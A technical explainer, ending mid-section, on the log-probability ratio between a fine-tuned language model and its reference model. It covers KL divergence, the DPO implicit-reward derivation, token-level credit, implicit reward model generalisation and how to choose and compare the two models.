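# Using the probability ratio between a fine-tuned model and its reference model to guide generation and exploration

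## The two models and the ratio of their probabilities

A large language model writes text one token (a short piece of text) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability at each step. Fine-tuning trains the model further for a narrower purpose, such as answering questions or solving mathematics problems, by changing those probabilities. Running the fine-tuned model and a copy from before fine-tuning, called the reference model, on the same text shows which tokens became more probable and which less. Researchers usually measure the change with the log-ratio, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. They use it to steer a model's output, score single steps of a solution, supply a reward during training and direct a search for unusual answers. None of these uses needs a separately trained reward model, the extra network that grades responses in older methods.

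We call the model after fine-tuning the tuned model; papers on reinforcement learning usually call it the "policy". The reference model is the fixed model it is compared with, in most cases the checkpoint (saved set of parameters) from which fine-tuning started.

### Tokens, logits and softmax

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words or single characters, all from a fixed vocabulary. The word "unicorn", for instance, takes two tokens, "unic" and "#orn", in an example that Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, give. For every token in the vocabulary the last layer of the network puts out a number, the logit, which may be positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

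p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 0.69 higher than another's is about twice as probable, and adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Comparisons of two models should therefore start from log-probabilities. Subtracting one model's raw logits from the other's leaves an arbitrary offset that is the same for every token at one position but differs between positions, so the sum over a whole response is not the log of the probability ratio.

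To generate text, a program draws one token from the distribution, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a complete response is therefore a product, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out:

p(response | prompt) = p(y_1 | prompt) × p(y_2 | prompt, y_1) × p(y_3 | prompt, y_1, y_2) × ...

The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as a response gets longer. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003. Programs add the natural logarithms of the token probabilities instead, which here gives a more manageable number, about -10.5.

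### What fine-tuning does to a model

A model that has only been pretrained on web text continues whatever text it receives. Lambert shows this by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gave the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline for gambling legislation and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which went through several stages of fine-tuning, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

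Those stages differ in where the training signal comes from. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in a set of example answers. Preference fine-tuning shifts probability toward whole responses that people prefer, or that a model of their judgements rates higher. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several answers to a problem and a program checks each one, for instance by comparing the final number with the known result or by running unit tests on code. Training then makes the correct answers more probable, without needing example answers or preference judgements. It returns to the same problems, sometimes hundreds of times. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR, scores each answer against the average of its group, so a problem that the model always solves or never solves provides no training signal.

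RLVR changes a model's next-token distributions at relatively few positions. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared the distributions of Qwen2.5-32B and its RLVR-trained versions at every position in responses that the trained versions had written to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. It measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and log 2 for distributions with no overlap. The divergence was near zero at more than 98% of positions with SimpleRL, a fairly restrictive training recipe, and at more than 83% with DAPO, a looser variant of GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed the distributions at many more positions. The changes under RLVR clustered near the start of a response and, more weakly, near its end.

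These few positions matter, as the team showed by swapping tokens between the two models during generation. Inserting a small fraction of the RLVR model's tokens into the base model's text recovered the gain in accuracy, and inserting a similarly small number of base tokens into the RLVR model's text eliminated it. The log-ratio over an RLVR-trained model's solution should therefore stay close to zero for long stretches, with a few tokens accounting for most of the difference.

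### Defining the log-ratio

For a single token after a given preceding text, the definition is

log-ratio = log p_tuned(token | preceding text) - log p_ref(token | preceding text)

with natural logarithms throughout. Both models must see the same preceding text, whichever of them wrote it.

Suppose only four tokens are possible at some point in a solution. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.099 and 0.001, and the tuned model gives them 0.50, 0.45, 0.04 and 0.01.

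| Token | p_ref | p_tuned | Ratio | Log-ratio | p_tuned × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.83 | -0.18 | -0.091 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.50 | 0.41 | 0.182 |
| C | 0.099 | 0.04 | 0.40 | -0.91 | -0.036 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10.0 | 2.30 | 0.023 |

Token B gained the most probability, 15 percentage points. Token D gained less than one point but has by far the largest log-ratio, because its probability rose tenfold. Since no probability can exceed 1, a token's log-ratio can't exceed -log p_ref. This limit is 0.51 for A and 6.91 for D, so only tokens with low probability under the reference model can have high log-ratios.

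Li and colleagues compared a large and a small language model and found that a nonsensical token can have the highest log-ratio. After a sentence about Barack Obama's birthplace, the token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 in a billion under the large model and 8 in a hundred trillion under the small one. Its log-ratio was 10.6, far above that of the correct continuation, "1961". A correct token can also have a log-ratio near zero. In their "unicorn" example, both models give "#orn" a probability near 0.99 after "unic", so its log-ratio is only 0.0006.

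A high log-ratio on a rare token may reflect something the model learned or only noise in two tiny probabilities, and the ratio alone isn't enough to tell which. The Qwen team's companion paper, *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), sorted tokens by their log-ratio between an RLVR-trained model and its base. Those with the highest values had clearly lower probabilities than the rest in both models, and training had raised them substantially. The way training updates logits helps explain this. A training step on a sampled token with probability p changes that token's logit in proportion to 1 - p and moves the other logits by the same total in the opposite direction. The total change is therefore proportional to 2(1 - p), so tokens that are already near certain hardly move. When the team limited training samples to the most probable tokens, those making up the top 95%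 of the probability, the trained model did markedly worse.

*EP-GRPO* (2026), a training method that uses token log-ratios as feedback, treats a positive log-ratio as greater confidence than the reference model has. This is correct, but the token can still be unlikely under the tuned model. For example, token D has a log-ratio of 2.30, and the tuned model picks it only 1% of the time.

The log-ratio of a whole response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, because the probabilities multiply. *Se-DPO* (2026) uses this sum to divide the credit for a response among its tokens. If, for simplicity, the four probabilities above held at three positions in a row, the response B, D, A would have a log-ratio of 0.41 + 2.30 - 0.18 = 2.53. The tuned model would be 12.5 times as likely as the reference to write it, and almost all of that factor would come from D. Length also matters, because a log-ratio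 of only 0.01 per token, too small to notice at any one position, adds up to 10 over a thousand tokens.

### KL divergence, the average of the log-ratio

The last column of the table weights each log-ratio by how often the tuned model produces the token. Its sum is 0.078, and this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the tuned model from the reference at that position:

KL(p_tuned || p_ref) = Σ_v p_tuned(v) × [log p_tuned(v) - log p_ref(v)]

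A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, even though single log-ratios may well be negative. The order of the two models matters. With the roles exchanged, the average runs over tokens drawn from the reference model:

KL(p_ref || p_tuned) = Σ_v p_ref(v) × [log p_ref(v) - log p_tuned(v)]

In the example this comes to 0.075. The two totals happen to be close, but they react to different changes. KL(p_tuned || p_ref) grows large when the tuned model gives substantial probability to something very unlikely under the reference, while KL(p_ref || p_tuned) grows large when the tuned model gives very little probability to something likely under the reference. Token D adds 0.023 to KL(p_tuned || p_ref) and subtracts 0.002 from KL(p_ref || p_tuned). Training penalties that keep a model near its starting point mostly use KL(p_tuned || p_ref), which the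 literature calls the reverse KL.

The log-ratio is positive on average over text that the tuned model wrote, because its average there is KL(p_tuned || p_ref), which is positive whenever the two models differ. Over text that the reference model wrote, the average is −KL(p_ref || p_tuned), which is negative. We should therefore expect a positive total for a response from the tuned model, whether or not the response is good.

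Lambert describes the usual way to estimate the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over responses without summing over all possible responses. The tuned model writes a response, and each model then processes the finished text in a single pass. The next step is to convert the logits to log-probabilities and, for each token in the response, subtract the reference model's log-probability from the tuned model's. The sum of these differences is the response's log-ratio and also a one-sample estimate of the KL divergence. A single estimate can be negative, but the average over many responses converges to the true value.

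### Importance ratios, surprisal and entropy

Papers on reinforcement learning also use a second probability ratio that is written in almost the same way. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm GRPO is based on, divides the current model's probability for a token by the probability under the "old" policy, the version of the model that wrote the current batch of training text. Training often takes several steps on one batch, so after the first step the current model differs slightly from the one that wrote the text. Multiplying by this importance ratio corrects for the mismatch. PPO also clips the ratio, commonly to between 0.8 and 1.2, to keep any one batch from changing the model too much.

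The denominator of the importance ratio changes every few steps, while the reference model stays fixed throughout the run. At the first step on each new batch, the importance ratio equals 1 for every token, even if the model has already changed a lot since the start of training. Suppose token B had probability 0.44 when the current batch was generated and has probability 0.45 now. Its importance ratio is 1.02, while its ratio to the reference is 1.5. Standard GRPO uses the clipped importance ratio in its main term and compares the model with the reference in a separate KL penalty. Many RLVR recipes, including DAPO, have dropped the penalty, but the log-ratio can still be computed for models trained that way if someone saved the starting checkpoint.

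Surprisal is -log p(token) under one model. It is high for any improbable token, whether or not training changed that token's probability. Under the tuned model, C has a surprisal of 3.2 and D has one of 4.6, so both look unusual, although training made C less probable and D more probable. The log-ratio is the reference model's surprisal minus the tuned model's, so its sign shows whether training made a token more or less probable. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, a study of exploration in RLVR, found that surprisal mostly picks up rare wording and uncommon numbers, which often leave the line of reasoning unchanged.

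Entropy is the average surprisal over all tokens at a position under one model: H = -Σ_v p(v) log p(v). It measures how open the choice of token is. Lee and colleagues report that entropy rises where there are several viable ways to continue a solution and drops during routine calculation, though it also spikes when a model restates the problem. In the four-token example, entropy is 0.90 under the reference model and 0.88 under the tuned model. It barely changes, even though B's probability rises by half and C's falls by more than half.

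Real models behave similarly. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* plotted entropy, KL divergence and log-ratio for text from RLVR-trained models and from their base models. The entropy and KL histograms were nearly identical for both, but the log-ratios had a positive tail of tokens that the trained model favours and a negative tail of tokens that the base model favours. *Sparse but Critical* found that DAPO also overturned choices the base model had been confident about, so high entropy does not reliably indicate where training changed the model.

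### Where the comparison comes from

The log-ratio entered this field from control theory, as a penalty. Todorov (2009) described a controller that is penalized for steering a system away from its passive dynamics, the way it would move if left alone. The penalty is the KL divergence between the controlled and passive dynamics, written as an expected log-ratio. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to networks that generate sequences. It trained a network on melodies, froze a copy, and then trained the network further on rules of music theory while penalizing departures from the frozen copy. The same method was used to generate drug-like molecules, and penalties of this kind later became standard in fine-tuning language models. Li and colleagues (2022) used the difference of log-probabilities to choose tokens during generation, without any training. Their method,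 contrastive decoding, discards tokens to which a large "expert" model assigns too low a probability, then picks those whose log-probability under the expert most exceeds that under a small "amateur" model. The amateur was a smaller model of the same family, so the difference reflected size, whereas in later work it reflects fine-tuning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) returned to the KL penalty and showed that the reward in such training equals the log-ratio between the best attainable model and the reference, multiplied by the strength of the penalty, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

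## What the ratio measures and when it can be read as a reward

*Direct Preference Optimization* justifies treating a log-ratio as a reward with a short derivation. The derivation is exact for a tuned model at the optimum of one particular training objective. Few real models reach that optimum, so it helps to distinguish the steps that depend on it from those that hold for any two models.

### Deriving the implicit reward

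Fix a prompt, and let r(y) be the reward for a response y. Training with a KL penalty looks for the distribution p over responses that maximises

Σ_y p(y) r(y) - β KL(p || p_ref)

where β, a positive number, sets the price of moving away from the reference model. Since the KL divergence is an average log-ratio, the two terms combine into one sum:

Σ_y p(y) × [r(y) - β log(p(y) / p_ref(y))]

Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model:

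p*(y) = p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(p*(y) / p_ref(y)) + β log Z. With this in place of r(y), the objective becomes

β log Z - β KL(p || p*)

Only the last term depends on p, and it is largest, at zero, when p = p*. The rearranged equation is then the identity behind DPO, as Direct Preference Optimization is known for short:

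β log(p*(y) / p_ref(y)) = r(y) - β log Z

Suppose a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, β is 0.5, and the reference model solves the problem 20% of the time. The formula multiplies the weight of each correct response by exp(1/0.5), about 7.39. Z is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 7.39 = 2.28, and the optimal model solves the problem 65% of the time. Correct responses have an implicit reward of 0.59 and wrong ones -0.41, a difference of exactly 1, the same as between the program's rewards. On an easier problem, which the reference model solves 90% of the time, Z is 6.75 and the implicit rewards are both lower, at 0.05 and -0.95, but still differ by 1.

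The term β log Z is the same for all responses to one prompt, so it cancels when we compare them, but not when we compare responses to different prompts. Pooling responses to many problems and keeping those with the highest log-ratios would favour correct answers to hard problems over equally correct answers to easy ones. Released models often come without the value of β, but we don't need it to rank responses to one prompt, because any positive β gives the same order.

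DPO relies on this cancellation. Its data are pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, and the usual model for such data, the Bradley–Terry model, puts the probability that people prefer response a to response b at σ(r(a) - r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(-x)). The subtraction removes β log Z, which nobody could compute directly because it sums over every possible response. DPO substitutes implicit rewards for r and adjusts the tuned model until they predict the recorded preferences. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, write the resulting optimum without any reward:

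p*(a) / p*(b) = p_ref(a) / p_ref(b) × (odds that people prefer a to b)^(1/β)

If three in four people prefer a to b, the odds in favour of a are 3 to 1. The ratio of a's probability to b's is then 9 times as large under the optimal model as under the reference when β = 0.5, and 59,049 times as large when β = 0.1.

Because only differences between implicit rewards count, the sign of a single one is not very informative, and a good answer can have a negative log-ratio even when training worked as intended. DPO training often makes the preferred responses less probable, and *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna et al., 2024) explains why. The reference model has usually been fine-tuned on those same responses, so they resemble text it would generate. For text sampled from the reference model, the average log-ratio is -KL(p_ref || p_tuned), which starts at zero and becomes negative as the models diverge.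 In the paper's experiment, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected responses both fell while the gap between them widened. Without the supervised fine-tuning stage, the implicit rewards of preferred responses stayed above zero.

### From whole responses to single tokens

The original derivation of DPO treats a response as one choice and, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out, leaves open how to divide the credit among its tokens. The division follows from the way probabilities multiply. Take the first few tokens of a response and consider every way in which the reference model might finish it. The average ratio of the two models' probabilities over those completions is

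Σ_rest p_ref(rest | partial) × p_tuned(partial, rest) / p_ref(partial, rest) = p_tuned(partial) / p_ref(partial)

The reference model's probability for the full text cancels, and summing the tuned model's probabilities over all endings leaves its probability for the partial text. If R is the implicit reward of a finished response, its ratio is exp(R/β), and so

β log(p_tuned(partial) / p_ref(partial)) = β log E_ref[exp(R/β) | partial]

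Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove this in *RFG* for diffusion language models, which start from fully masked text and can unmask it in any order. Their proof adapts an earlier one for models that write from left to right. The right-hand side is a soft value, the logarithm of the average exponentiated reward. It exceeds the ordinary average whenever the outcome is uncertain, because exponentiation gives extra weight to the best completions, especially when β is small. Adding one token changes the left-hand side by β times that token's log-ratio, so a token's implicit reward is the change in soft value it produces.

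The problem that has a 20% success rate illustrates this, again assuming the tuned model is the exact optimum. The soft values below use the program's rewards of 1 and 0.

| Point in the solution | Reference model's chance of finishing correctly | Soft value | Implicit reward of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 20% | 0.41 | |
| Chooses a suitable method | 50% | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Routine algebra | 50% | 0.72 | 0.00 |
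| Spots a special case | 90% | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| States the correct answer | 100% | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The step scores add up to 0.59, the implicit reward of the whole response (the rounded entries add up to 0.60). The routine algebra scores zero even though the solution needs it, because the reference model would have got it right anyway. A step's score depends on how much it improves the reference model's chances, so a wrong step from which that model usually recovers would score only slightly below zero.

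Rafailov and colleagues derive a more general form, for rewards that may arrive at any token:

β log(p*(token) / p_ref(token)) = r(token) + V(text after the token) - V(text before it)

where V is the soft value of what is still to come. The log-ratio gives only the total, so it can't separate a reward earned at this token from better prospects later on. Many different token rewards lead to the same optimal model and the same preferences between complete responses. They also prove that every language model is the optimum for some token-level reward. An implicit reward therefore exists for any pair of models, however badly one of them was trained, and finding one is no evidence that it tracks quality.

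Their evidence that real models divide credit sensibly among tokens is encouraging but thin, because it comes from a hand-picked example. They trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO to summarise Reddit posts, then scored each token in two summaries of a post about a job offer. One summary was correct. In the other, they had changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The token scores differed mainly at the two errors, even though the training data ranked only whole summaries. They call for a larger study.

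The same relation also works in reverse. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) learns the soft value from data and uses it to guide the reference model, which in theory leads to the same optimum.

### The ratio as information

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, reach the log-ratio without starting from a reward. They treat the reference model as a prior distribution over texts and the tuned model as the posterior after learning some fact X about the text, for example that it is safe or mathematically correct. X must depend on the text alone, whichever model wrote it. Bayes' rule then gives

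p_tuned(y) = p_ref(y) × P(X | y) / P(X)

The log-ratio is therefore log P(X | y) - log P(X), which measures how much more likely X is for the text y than for the reference model's text in general. If fine-tuning taught a model to write safe sentences, the sentences with high ratios are the safe ones. Dividing the ratios by their sum turns them into a probability distribution over texts, which Won and colleagues call the Differential Information Distribution.

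The two readings agree when P(X | y) is proportional to exp(r(y)/β), because Bayes' rule then gives the formula for p*, up to constants. Won and colleagues also prove that if a preference dataset encodes the information separating the reference from a target model, the log-ratio is the only form of reward (up to a constant) with which preference training recovers the target. This justifies DPO's reward without appealing to a KL penalty. The condition is demanding, however, because the rejected responses must come from a model that differs from the reference in the same way as the reference differs from the target, up to the power β.

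Nobody builds datasets to that specification, so they tested how well real ones fit it. They trained Mistral 7B on two instruction-following datasets at four values of β, with either the log-ratio or the tuned model's log-probability alone as the reward. A separate reward model gave higher scores to the models trained with the log-ratio. The preferences in these datasets seem to describe a change from the reference model better than they describe a finished target.

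Reading the log-ratio as a reward assumes more than the information reading does, because it attributes the change in the model to a goal. The information reading applies to any change, even an accidental one, because a suitable X exists for every pair of models. X might be "this answer is correct", but it might equally be "this answer is long" or "this answer resembles the training examples".

For chat models, X is probably a broad mixture. Won and colleagues estimate the entropy of the information in the UltraFeedback preference dataset at 464 to 696 nats, depending on β, compared with 375 for the reference model's responses. They argue that learning such diffuse information spreads a model's probability more widely, which would be another reason preferred responses lose probability under DPO. They also tried a DPO variant designed to concentrate probability, which did better on question-answering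 benchmarks but mostly worse on open-ended instructions. The entropy estimates are noisy (Won and colleagues mark one as a likely outlier), and the argument linking entropy to spreading is qualitative. Still, a log-ratio from general preference training probably reflects many habits of style and tone as well as factual accuracy.

### What the reward reading assumes

The identity describes p*, and a real tuned model is only an approximation to it. We can write the resulting error exactly:

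β log(p_tuned / p_ref) = r - β log Z + β log(p_tuned / p*)

The last term is the deviation from the intended reward, which Chen and colleagues accept as unavoidable for models trained by reinforcement learning. This deviation can rank a correct answer below a wrong one. In the example with the 20% success rate, if training left one oddly worded correct solution at a tenth of its optimal probability, its implicit reward would be 1.15 too low. At -0.56, it would rank below the wrong answers. Kim and colleagues note that training often misses the optimum because models have limited capacity and optimisation is imperfect.

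The reference model in the ratio must be the same one used in the penalty. Using another model q instead adds β log(p_ref / q) to the score, which measures how the true reference differs from q. This matters because most released models are trained in several stages. Lambert associates supervised fine-tuning mainly with format, preference fine-tuning with style, and RLVR with performance on checkable tasks. Comparing an RLVR-trained model with its pretrained base model therefore mixes format and style into what looks like a score for correctness.

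Finally, r reflects whatever training rewarded, including any mistakes. In theory, searching for the most probable response under an optimal tuned model is the same as searching for the highest reward after subtracting the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues tried this on their summarisation models with beam search, which extends several candidate texts in parallel and keeps the most probable. Using five beams improved the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15%. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. The implicit reward was a useful guide near the model's usual output, but a wider search found summaries that were not good despite their high scores.

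### Instruction-tuned models and training without a KL term

The token-level soft-value equation holds without these assumptions for any two models that give every token nonzero probability. Without them, however, the log-ratio is no longer linked to an outside reward. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that the log-ratio corresponds to quality in instruction-tuned models, and they test this by using the ratio to guide generation.

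If supervised fine-tuning brings a model close to the distribution of its example answers, the log-ratio measures how much more typical a text is of those examples than of the reference model's writing. It can be a good guide to quality when the examples are better than what the reference model writes, but it also reflects every other difference between the two, such as length, layout and frequently used phrases.

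For RLVR recipes without a KL penalty, such as DAPO, the exact optimum would put all the probability on the responses with the highest reward, and the log-ratio of every other response would go to minus infinity. Training stops long before that, and the stopping point takes over the role of β. To see how, suppose that each update multiplies a response's probability by exp(ηr), with η a small step size, and then rescales the total to 1. This is the optimum for a KL penalty of strength 1/η measured from the previous version of the model. After T updates,

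p_tuned(y) ∝ p_ref(y) exp(ηT r(y))

which has the same form as p*, with β equal to 1/(ηT).

Actual algorithms only roughly match this. The strength of GRPO's training signal depends on the problem, so the effective β varies from prompt to prompt. The probabilities of responses the model never sampled change only because they depend on the same parameters as those of sampled responses. Ranking answers to the same problem by log-ratio may still be informative, but no fixed β converts the size of a log-ratio into a reward.

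### How well implicit rewards generalise

An implicit reward might be accurate on responses like those in the training data but not on others. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares implicit reward models with explicit ones, which compute the score from the network's hidden representation of the whole response (the vector in the last layer, before the logits). The two can share the same starting model, data and loss function and differ only in how they compute the score. Earlier studies had found that explicit models usually rank unfamiliar responses more accurately.

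An implicit reward model can learn to distinguish correct responses from wrong ones without learning to generate correct ones reliably. Razin and colleagues prove that it can score every correct response higher than every wrong one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.5, the factor is 7.4. If the reference model generates a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the tuned model can separate correct from wrong perfectly and still generate a correct answer fewer than eight times in a billion. This contradicts a common explanation that implicit reward models have the harder job because raising a response's reward means raising its probability, which would require them to learn to write correct answers as well as recognise them.

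They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes through a graph that visit every vertex once. These are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. Pythia-1B, trained as an implicit reward model, distinguished correct cycles from incorrect ones in 99.3% of test pairs but generated no correct cycles itself. The explicit version distinguished them in 98.0% of pairs.

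Their own explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on the exact tokens. They worked out how one training step on a pair of responses changes the reward of a third response, assuming for simplicity that hidden representations stay fixed. For an explicit model, the change depends only on how similar the representations are, and these largely encode meaning. For an implicit model, it also depends on whether the responses use the same tokens. When two different tokens would both fit the context, raising the probability of one tends to lower that of the other, because probabilities sum to one, so training on a good answer can reduce the reward of a paraphrase. For one-token responses, they prove that an implicit model stays at 50% accuracy on tokens absent from the training data, however long training lasts. An explicit model can generalise to them if its representations are well organised.

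Razin and colleagues showed this effect in a small experiment. They trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer answers that agree with a statement over answers that disagree, using four handwritten answers of each kind. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked these answers perfectly. On paraphrases of the answers, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had reversed the implicit models' ranking of the paraphrases, as the analysis of competing tokens suggests it can.

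The larger experiments used six models of up to 8 billion parameters. For models trained on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, the "reworded" test used paraphrases and French and Spanish translations, and the "new subject" test used mathematics and code. For models trained on RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems, the reworded test used a different mathematics benchmark, and the new subject test used chat and code. The table gives the share of pairs that each type ranked correctly.

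| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Reworded | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | New subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Reworded | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | New subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The most worrying result for work on reasoning is the fall from 97.2% to 51.5% when the mathematics stayed similar but the form of the solutions changed. For chat-trained models tested on new subjects, however, implicit rewards were ahead by about ten points. Razin and colleagues have no explanation for this and expect that factors besides token cues play a part. They found that neither removing the reference model from the implicit reward nor training the explicit model on every intermediate token accounted for the gap.

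These models learned from fixed pairs of responses, and the tests covered complete responses, not single steps. The problem should be smaller when an RLVR-trained model scores its own solutions, because the wording is familiar to it, although none of these experiments tested that. The risk is greater when the ratio is used to score text from another model or a correct solution in an unusual style.

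A log-ratio reflects everything that training changed, including side effects on wording that nobody intended to reward. Even after perfect training, it would measure correctness only to the extent that training rewarded it. For example, if a program checks only the final number, a solution with two errors that cancel gets full reward. The optimal tuned model then gives the faulty steps positive log-ratios whenever they make the right number more likely.

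## Choosing the two models and testing their ratio

A log-ratio picks up every difference between the two models, so its meaning depends on the choice of reference. Many reasoning models went through pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning on instructions, then RLVR. This leaves three possible references: the pretrained base, the instruction-tuned checkpoint from which RLVR started, and a checkpoint saved during the RLVR run. On any text, the log-ratios of successive stages add up:

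log(p_RL / p_base) = log(p_RL / p_instruct) + log(p_instruct / p_base)

Using the instruction-tuned checkpoint as the reference removes the last term, and with it whatever instruction tuning taught the model.

### What each reference leaves in the ratio

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) gave a simple way to see what that last term contains. A chat model writes an answer, always taking its most probable token, and the base model then ranks each of those tokens. A token counts as unshifted if the base model ranks it first, and as shifted if it falls outside the base model's top three. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) summarises such comparisons as finding almost all the divergence in discourse markers, polite phrases and safety disclaimers. *Nudging* (2024) found that chat models and their bases disagree more often where the base is uncertain. If the reference is a pretrained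 base model, the log-ratio may therefore be highest on a friendly opening.

Changes from the supervised stage can also outweigh those from RLVR. *Sparse but Critical* trained two Qwen2.5 models both ways, using the same amount of data and the same number of steps. Supervised fine-tuning changed the parameters 2.4 times as much as RLVR in the 32B model and about 7 times as much in the 7B model.

Some RLVR models start from the base model without instruction tuning, so the base model is the right reference for them. *The Imitation Game* (2026) ranked tokens in the same way for models trained with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO. GRPO disturbed the base model's preferences much less, and the words it shifted related to calculation, tracking constraints and making decisions. A good default is therefore the checkpoint where RLVR started, whether base or instruction-tuned. Razin and colleagues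 also describe the starting model as the standard reference for implicit reward models.

Even this default doesn't isolate reasoning. *Sparse but Critical* links the rise in divergence near the end of responses to answer formatting and the decision to stop. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) learned one fixed bias per token and added it to the logits at every step. This improved accuracy on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, even though the biases don't depend on the problem. They suggest the biases can capture reusable cues for formatting, finishing and stopping. An RLVR-trained model probably also learns such cues, and averaging a token's log-ratio over many contexts gives a rough idea of how much they contribute.

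If the reference model is a checkpoint from the same run, the ratio reflects only what RLVR changed after that checkpoint. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked the log-probabilities of tokens in a fixed set of base-model solutions throughout training. In all 13 settings, a straight line fit the typical token well (R² above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect fit). Tokens such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more probable, while "earlier" and "alternatively" became less so. If the change is nearly linear, a checkpoint from halfway through training gives about half the log-ratio that the starting model gives, in much the same direction. Using the halfway checkpoint is mainly worthwhile when the model learned something unwanted in the first half of the run, such as an answer format. Two checkpoints a few steps apart make a poor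 pair, because single updates are noisy and add up to a steady drift only over longer stretches.

When the ratio serves as a reward during training, updating the reference model can work better than keeping it fixed. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) compared using the starting model as the reference with using the version that generated the current batch. With Qwen3-0.6B, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 15.2% with the fixed reference and 16.7% with the updated one. In distillation, the reference can also be the teacher's checkpoint from before RL.

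### What the two models must share

Both models need the same tokenizer, since a token's log-ratio requires a probability from each. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared Gemma and Llama models, which have different vocabularies, so they had to limit the comparison to one-word answers and to the 85,517 tokens that both vocabularies contain. In longer text, the two tokenizers would split words in different places, so positions would not line up. Checkpoints of one model normally share a tokenizer, and so do many smaller models of the same family, which is why steering methods can use a ratio computed from them. But fine-tuning sometimes adds special tokens, and the reference model's probabilities for those are meaningless.

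Both models need the same prompt, including the chat template, the fixed markers that surround the user's message and the reply. If only the tuned model's prompt includes the template, the log-ratio also measures the template's effect. Even with matching prompts, a base model that was never trained on the template may assign low probability to the expected layout of a reply, which changes the log-ratio without reflecting a difference in reasoning. Repeating the comparison with a plain prompt for both models shows how much the template affects the result.

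Numerical differences between programs can distort the ratio. RL systems usually generate text with one program and compute updates with another. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two use different low-level routines, add numbers in a different order and round differently, so the same parameters give a token different probabilities. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the average gap was small, but the largest could reach 1.0, the maximum possible. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes tokens with a probability above 0.4 in the generating program and about 0.01 in the training program, which gives a log-ratio of about 3.7 for a model compared with itself.

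Improbable tokens are the most vulnerable to numerical error. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* that if no logit is off by more than a small ε, the error in the log-probability of a token with probability p is at most about 2ε(1 - p). For ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.001 for a token with probability 0.99 and nearly 0.1 for a very rare one. They also show that the generating program tends to overstate the probability of the rare tokens it picks, because an upward error makes a token more likely to be picked. Using the tuned model's log-probabilities saved during generation, but computing the reference model's in a training program, would therefore inflate the ratio for rare tokens, where it is already least reliable. Running the finished text through both models in the same program, at the same precision, is safer.

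The log-probabilities should also come from the full distributions. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches p and gives the rest zero probability, so the log-ratio is undefined for any token that only one model keeps.

### What the histograms show

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, the Qwen Pilot study from March 2026, tested the ratio on three public pairs of models. Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) and DAPO-Qwen were both fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-32B, and UniReason was fine-tuned from Qwen3-14B-Base. Each model generated 32 answers to every problem in AIME 2024, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.7.

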